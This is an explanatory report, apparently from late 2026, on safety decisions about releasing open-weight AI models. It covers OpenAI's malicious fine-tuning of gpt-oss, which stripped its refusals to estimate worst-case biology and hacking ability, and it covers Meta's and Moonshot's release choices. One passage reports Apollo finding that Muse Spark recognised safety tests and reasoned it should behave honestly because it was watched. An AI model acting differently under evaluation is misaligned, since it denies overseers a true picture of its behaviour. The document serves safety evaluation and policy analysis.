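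Mandatory testing might also exclude many open models in practice. A closed model can pass partly because its owner monitors users and blocks dangerous requests. A fair test of an open model would have to consider what people could do with it after removing its refusals. Amodei says tests should determine whether open models are riskier, and mentions new training methods that might make them safer. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models to pass safety tests before being sold or offered in the American market. This would treat American and Chinese developers alike, but anyone could still download a failed model from abroad.

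Scott Alexander, whose 2015 essay prompted Sutskever's email about sharing less, is less worried about open models than he was then. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could copy and improve. Frontier models now take so much computing power to build that people can run published weights but can't easily improve them. He also thinks users could lose out without open weights, which he writes might decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

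Alexander says most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral, and recommends that they don't use their political influence to seek a ban. He expects that criminals will first cause limited damage with open models, and that governments will then act anyway. He accepts that AI might improve too fast for a small biological attack to give warning of a large one. A late ban also wouldn't remove the weights already in circulation.

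Others in the debate are less willing to wait. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that open models will probably undermine most or all of the defences that Amodei proposed in an earlier essay. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier companies published their petition on pacing that development (Willison, 2026).

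If Ball is right that open weights reduce investment, people who want slower progress have an unexpected reason to support them. But smaller profits could reduce spending on safety, and no one would gain the authority to stop a dangerous project. A legal pause could provide that authority, but governments would need considerable power over laboratories to enforce it.

### The position in December 2026

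By autumn, the main proposals about open models were meant to help American ones. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote the use of American models and publicise the risks of Chinese alternatives, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a "safe harbor" for open weights. In law, a safe harbor usually protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions.

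Democrats then won control of Congress in the November midterm elections and take over in January. The result changed no rule about open models, but it made stronger regulation of frontier AI more likely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

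These powers could affect open developers more than closed ones, because the government could block an open model only before its release. Liability could matter even more, because few American companies would want to publish a strong model if courts held them responsible for copies that strangers had altered. None of the bills is law, and any that passed before President Trump left office would need his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

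Public hostility to AI companies doesn't clearly favour either side. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff attacked Silicon Valley's "titans" for building bunkers while warning that their AI could cause human extinction, according to a caption in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). A voter who shares his anger might want model weights published so that the titans don't control AI, or might want the government to stop them from building it.

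Supporters of open weights were still lobbying in December, when the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to them, citing lower costs. But they had lost their most prominent spokesman, Jensen Huang, who had led the industry's resistance in July with his first post on X and an Nvidia alliance for open security tools that grew to more than 230 members. He resigned from Nvidia, and three weeks later, in the first week of December, hostile members of both parties questioned him in Congress about chips diverted to China.

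## Safety decisions before a release that cannot be undone

The bills before Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but in 2025 and 2026 companies decided for themselves whether to publish their weights. OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot each had to judge what strangers might do with a model once they could alter it and the company could no longer recall it. OpenAI published a detailed account of how it tried to find out, which also shows a weakness in the usual argument for release.

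### OpenAI attacks its own model

In July 2025 Altman postponed gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open language model since GPT-2, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released it in August in two sizes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tested the larger model for OpenAI. They point out that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do by training the model further.

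Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell almost to zero with no loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They trained the biology version on specialist questions with access to a web browser, and the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not release either version.

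Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model's biological capability is "High" if it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so it compared the altered gpt-oss with o3. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On long questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts, though it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered version did about as well as o3.

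The hacking version improved very little. It scored below o3 on every test, and in simulated computer networks all the models failed completely unless the testers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could hardly fail that often on someone else's computers without being noticed. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time and giving up too soon, which training on hacking did not fix.

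OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. One exception was a new test using laboratory procedures that experts had never put online. gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on that test, even before the hostile training.

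These results are reassuring about the attacker OpenAI imagined, but they don't establish the worst anyone could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology texts OpenAI had left out. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in the training data, which was much milder than EleutherAI's filtering and made no visible difference to the model's biology scores. OpenAI also designed the tests, ran most of them and judged the results, although SecureBio and the evaluation group METR gave feedback.

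### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI's comparison with other open models was an estimate of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = harm people could do with the release − harm they could do without it

The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If criminals can already download a model that is just as useful to them, keeping a second one private protects hardly anyone. OpenAI applied this reasoning fairly strictly. It compared a version of gpt-oss trained for misuse with rival models that had not had the same training, so the rivals' scores probably understated what they could do.

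This reasoning becomes a problem when many developers follow it in turn. Suppose each will publish a model if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open model on a 100-point test of dangerous ability. The best open model starts at 40, and experts believe 70 is enough to help an amateur build a weapon. Six releases, each 5 points above the last, bring the best open model to 70, even though every developer has followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

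A developer also has to decide which existing tools to compare its model with when judging added risk. An open model that is no more capable than o3 can still add risk, because OpenAI controls who uses o3.

The baseline has risen quickly since gpt-oss came out. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking skills, reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its long attack scenarios. Closed models began to complete some in early 2026, and by the summer Moonshot's K3 had too. A developer who asked only whether a new model was more dangerous than those people could already download would have had to withhold a model with K3's hacking skills in 2025, but could have published it after K3 came out.

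A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, avoids this problem, but it eventually stops releases altogether if models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High at the current pace, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks. Filtering research since then has made such training harder, but no method reliably prevents it.

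### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it withheld the model's weights, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Meta may also have wanted to protect a new business, but its safety documents support the official reason better than a sceptic might expect.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on the day of the launch, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It sorts models into three levels by what they could do before Meta adds safeguards. A "high" model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and Meta may release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A "critical" model would be dangerous even to keep developing, or would make a catastrophe possible in a way no safeguard could prevent.

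Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark was high-risk in chemistry and biology without its safeguards. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a variant of the model, repeats this finding but gives the variant a final rating of "moderate or lower" as a chat service inside Meta's own product. Meta can filter users' questions and the model's answers in that service. Someone who downloaded the weights could turn off any filter and train the model to stop refusing requests, so the rating would not apply to an open release. By July, Meta also could not rule out high risk in hacking without safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

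Failing to rule out a danger is a weaker result than finding one. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the first Muse Spark could carry out many individual attack techniques but could not complete a full attack. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found that the model recognised safety tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. This makes good behaviour in tests less informative, which is a reason for caution when nobody can correct a mistake later.

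*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical forum post about the previous version of Meta's rules, had anticipated this outcome. It interpreted the rules to mean that Meta would keep a dangerous model's weights private but might still sell access to the model with reasonable protections.

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released openly in August, was a much easier decision. It has 30 billion weights, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for jobs such as coding and document analysis on a user's own machine. A model that small can store less specialist knowledge than Muse Spark, but Glimmer was trained on Muse Spark's outputs and could have acquired some of its dangerous knowledge as well as useful knowledge.

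### What changed by October

The release of Muse Spark 1.2's weights on 15 October is harder to explain. Three months earlier, Meta had been unable to clear version 1.1 in two fields without safeguards. Meta said it had given the open version more safety training and that the model met the release thresholds in its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently a successor to the April rules.

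More safety training is not enough by itself. OpenAI had shown that further training could bring refusals close to zero, and PyTorch announced on release day that its tools supported further training of Muse Spark Open. These tools help businesses adapt the model, but an attacker can also use them to remove its refusals.

Meta's April rules require it to consider attackers who can train an openly released model further. Meta must also train the model in dangerous subjects itself to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. If Meta followed the same procedure in October, version 1.2 must have stayed within the limits even after hostile training. Better tests might have resolved the earlier doubt, the safety training might have been unusually hard to undo, or the new framework might have set different thresholds. Meta didn't specify the reason in its announcement. It referred readers to the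 model card for detailed results and said that a full evaluation report would follow. The weights were already public, so a flaw that outsiders found in the full report could no longer affect the decision to release them.

Some of the April rules also make sense only for a closed service. Meta's example of an acceptable model refuses or safely answers at least 80 percent of a set of questions about biological weapons, and at least 40 percent when users try standard tricks to get around its refusals. Those figures would mean little for a model with open weights, because users can remove the refusals instead of tricking the model.

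### The board's new role

In April, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk could approve a release. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was also responsible for building the models, so he might have to weigh a delay against his own division's success. The company's board had only general oversight.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised that the independent directors would control the safety criteria and review each release. But the essay doesn't list the criteria, and the October announcement doesn't mention a board review. The April framework shows what such criteria can look like, but Meta wrote it before the directors had this role.

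That framework deals with the rising baseline by counting a catastrophe as "net new" if people could not cause it using existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Meta therefore compares its model with a world that has no such AI, so a competitor's release doesn't make the model look safer. The previous framework measured a model against what already existed, which the forum post called a loophole. The old approach partly remains in the "critical" level, which can apply to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, because a model is no longer unique once a competitor publishes an equal one.

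Meta still keeps its strongest models closed. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). A more advanced model, Muse Wonder, also remains closed. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Customers can use Meta's closed models, so Meta isn't hoarding them in the way Zuckerberg's essay condemned, but those customers still depend on Meta.

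### Kimi K3 and the government testers

Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking abilities. Neither institute had any authority over Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the weights were due.

In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

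The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into fully. On average, K3 completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven of ten. The simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it a way in.

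The institutes reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this hacking in their tests. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) goes further and describes K3 as having no safeguards against offensive use, but K3 may have refused other kinds of request.

Meta's rules give a rough idea of how a more cautious developer might have treated these results. Meta's examples of a high-risk model include one that completes a realistic attack on a company-sized network at least once in ten attempts without setting off standard alarms. K3 succeeded in one attempt in ten, but on a network where alarms had no consequences. Another example is a model that produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software, which K3 never fully achieved. On this evidence, K3 came close to Meta's high-risk level without clearly reaching it.

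The institutes tested K3 through an online service and did not report training it further, so their scores are closer to a minimum than to the worst case OpenAI tried to estimate. They also called the results preliminary and reported nothing about biology. Moonshot published the stronger K3.1 Pro less than four months later.

CAISI's other evaluations of Chinese open models were similar. It judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as a closed model from four months earlier and had a mixed record on safeguards. CAISI published that assessment 22 days after the weights came out, so it could help defenders prepare but could not influence the release.

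OpenAI and Meta have both published rules that outsiders can compare with their decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies, including companies in South Korea and Abu Dhabi. Published rules don't make a company safe, but they let critics point to a broken commitment. The government tests of K3 gave outsiders facts about the model's abilities, but no stated limit at which Moonshot would have kept the weights private.

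### When staff joined for openness

A company that recruits people by promising to release its models may find it harder to withhold one. Staff who accepted lower pay for the sake of openness might demand more if the company closed its models. A company that trains frontier models can afford the raises, but losing a few people it can't replace could hurt it much more. Executives might let the fear of losing them influence a close decision about whether to release a model.

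There is little public evidence that staff at these companies have resisted a safety decision in this way. The closest case is at DeepSeek, where staff were unhappy about a high price. That disagreement was about money, though people who care that much about access might also object to withholding a model. LeCun, the most prominent defender of openness at Meta, had left by the time the company kept Muse Spark closed. OpenAI researchers used their influence in 2026 mainly to ask for more caution.

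Openness could also affect safety decisions by influencing who makes them. Someone who chose an employer because it publishes its models probably thinks that publishing is usually safe, and may later help decide whether a test result is worrying. Results like Meta's "cannot rule out" leave a lot to judgement. This influence would be hard to detect from outside, because nobody would have to overrule anyone. Closed companies have the opposite bias, since their staff often own shares that could lose value if the company gave its best model away.

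Cautious researchers may also go elsewhere, leaving fewer people to argue for delay. Connor Leahy's move from EleutherAI to Conjecture is only a partial example, because he later joined EleutherAI's board. OpenAI was already becoming less open when Anthropic's founders left, so their departure is a poor example.

The consequences of breaking a promise are better documented. OpenAI had to defend its early promises in court years after it made them. Meta lost goodwill among developers when it closed Muse Spark. But Osmani, who collected their complaints, also called publishing a frontier model a "genuinely fraught decision" and thought competition, safety and regulation gave companies reasons to be cautious.

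Fear of breaking a promise to open a model can put pressure on a later safety review. Meta promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2, but announced the results of its safety evaluation only in October. If the tests were unfinished in August, a bad result would have forced Meta to choose between an unsafe release and another broken promise. The nine-week delay suggests that Meta was willing to be late, though engineering work could explain it equally well. A company can avoid this choice by announcing a release only after the tests, or by promising less, as Liang did when he told investors only that DeepSeek's strongest models would probably be open.

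### Outside scrutiny as a safeguard

Using openness to recruit could also make releases safer. Safety researchers often want to publish, and an employer that lets them can attract people who might otherwise stay at a university. Outsiders can then repeat the researchers' work on the released model and find mistakes that the company missed or chose not to disclose.

Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes models, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that open models put safety work "in many hands" and let outsiders inspect the choices developers made in training. It also accepts that people can misuse the models and that a release is irreversible. The company therefore asks both whether a model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against it are ready. It proposes releasing models in stages, choosing at each stage the most open option the evidence supports.

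Outsiders can do some testing without published weights. Irregular tested Muse Spark while it was closed, SecureBio tested gpt-oss before its release, and the two government institutes tested K3 as an online service. But in such cases the company can choose which outsiders to admit and what they may examine. Once the weights are public, researchers the company distrusts can test the model too, including by training it further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

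That freedom comes too late to prevent the model's release, but what researchers find can still improve the next model and help defenders prepare. Scrutiny protects the public most when the developer lets outsiders examine a model thoroughly before releasing its weights and is willing to change its plans. A week after the launch, K3's testers published results from one set of browser flaws and one simulated network.
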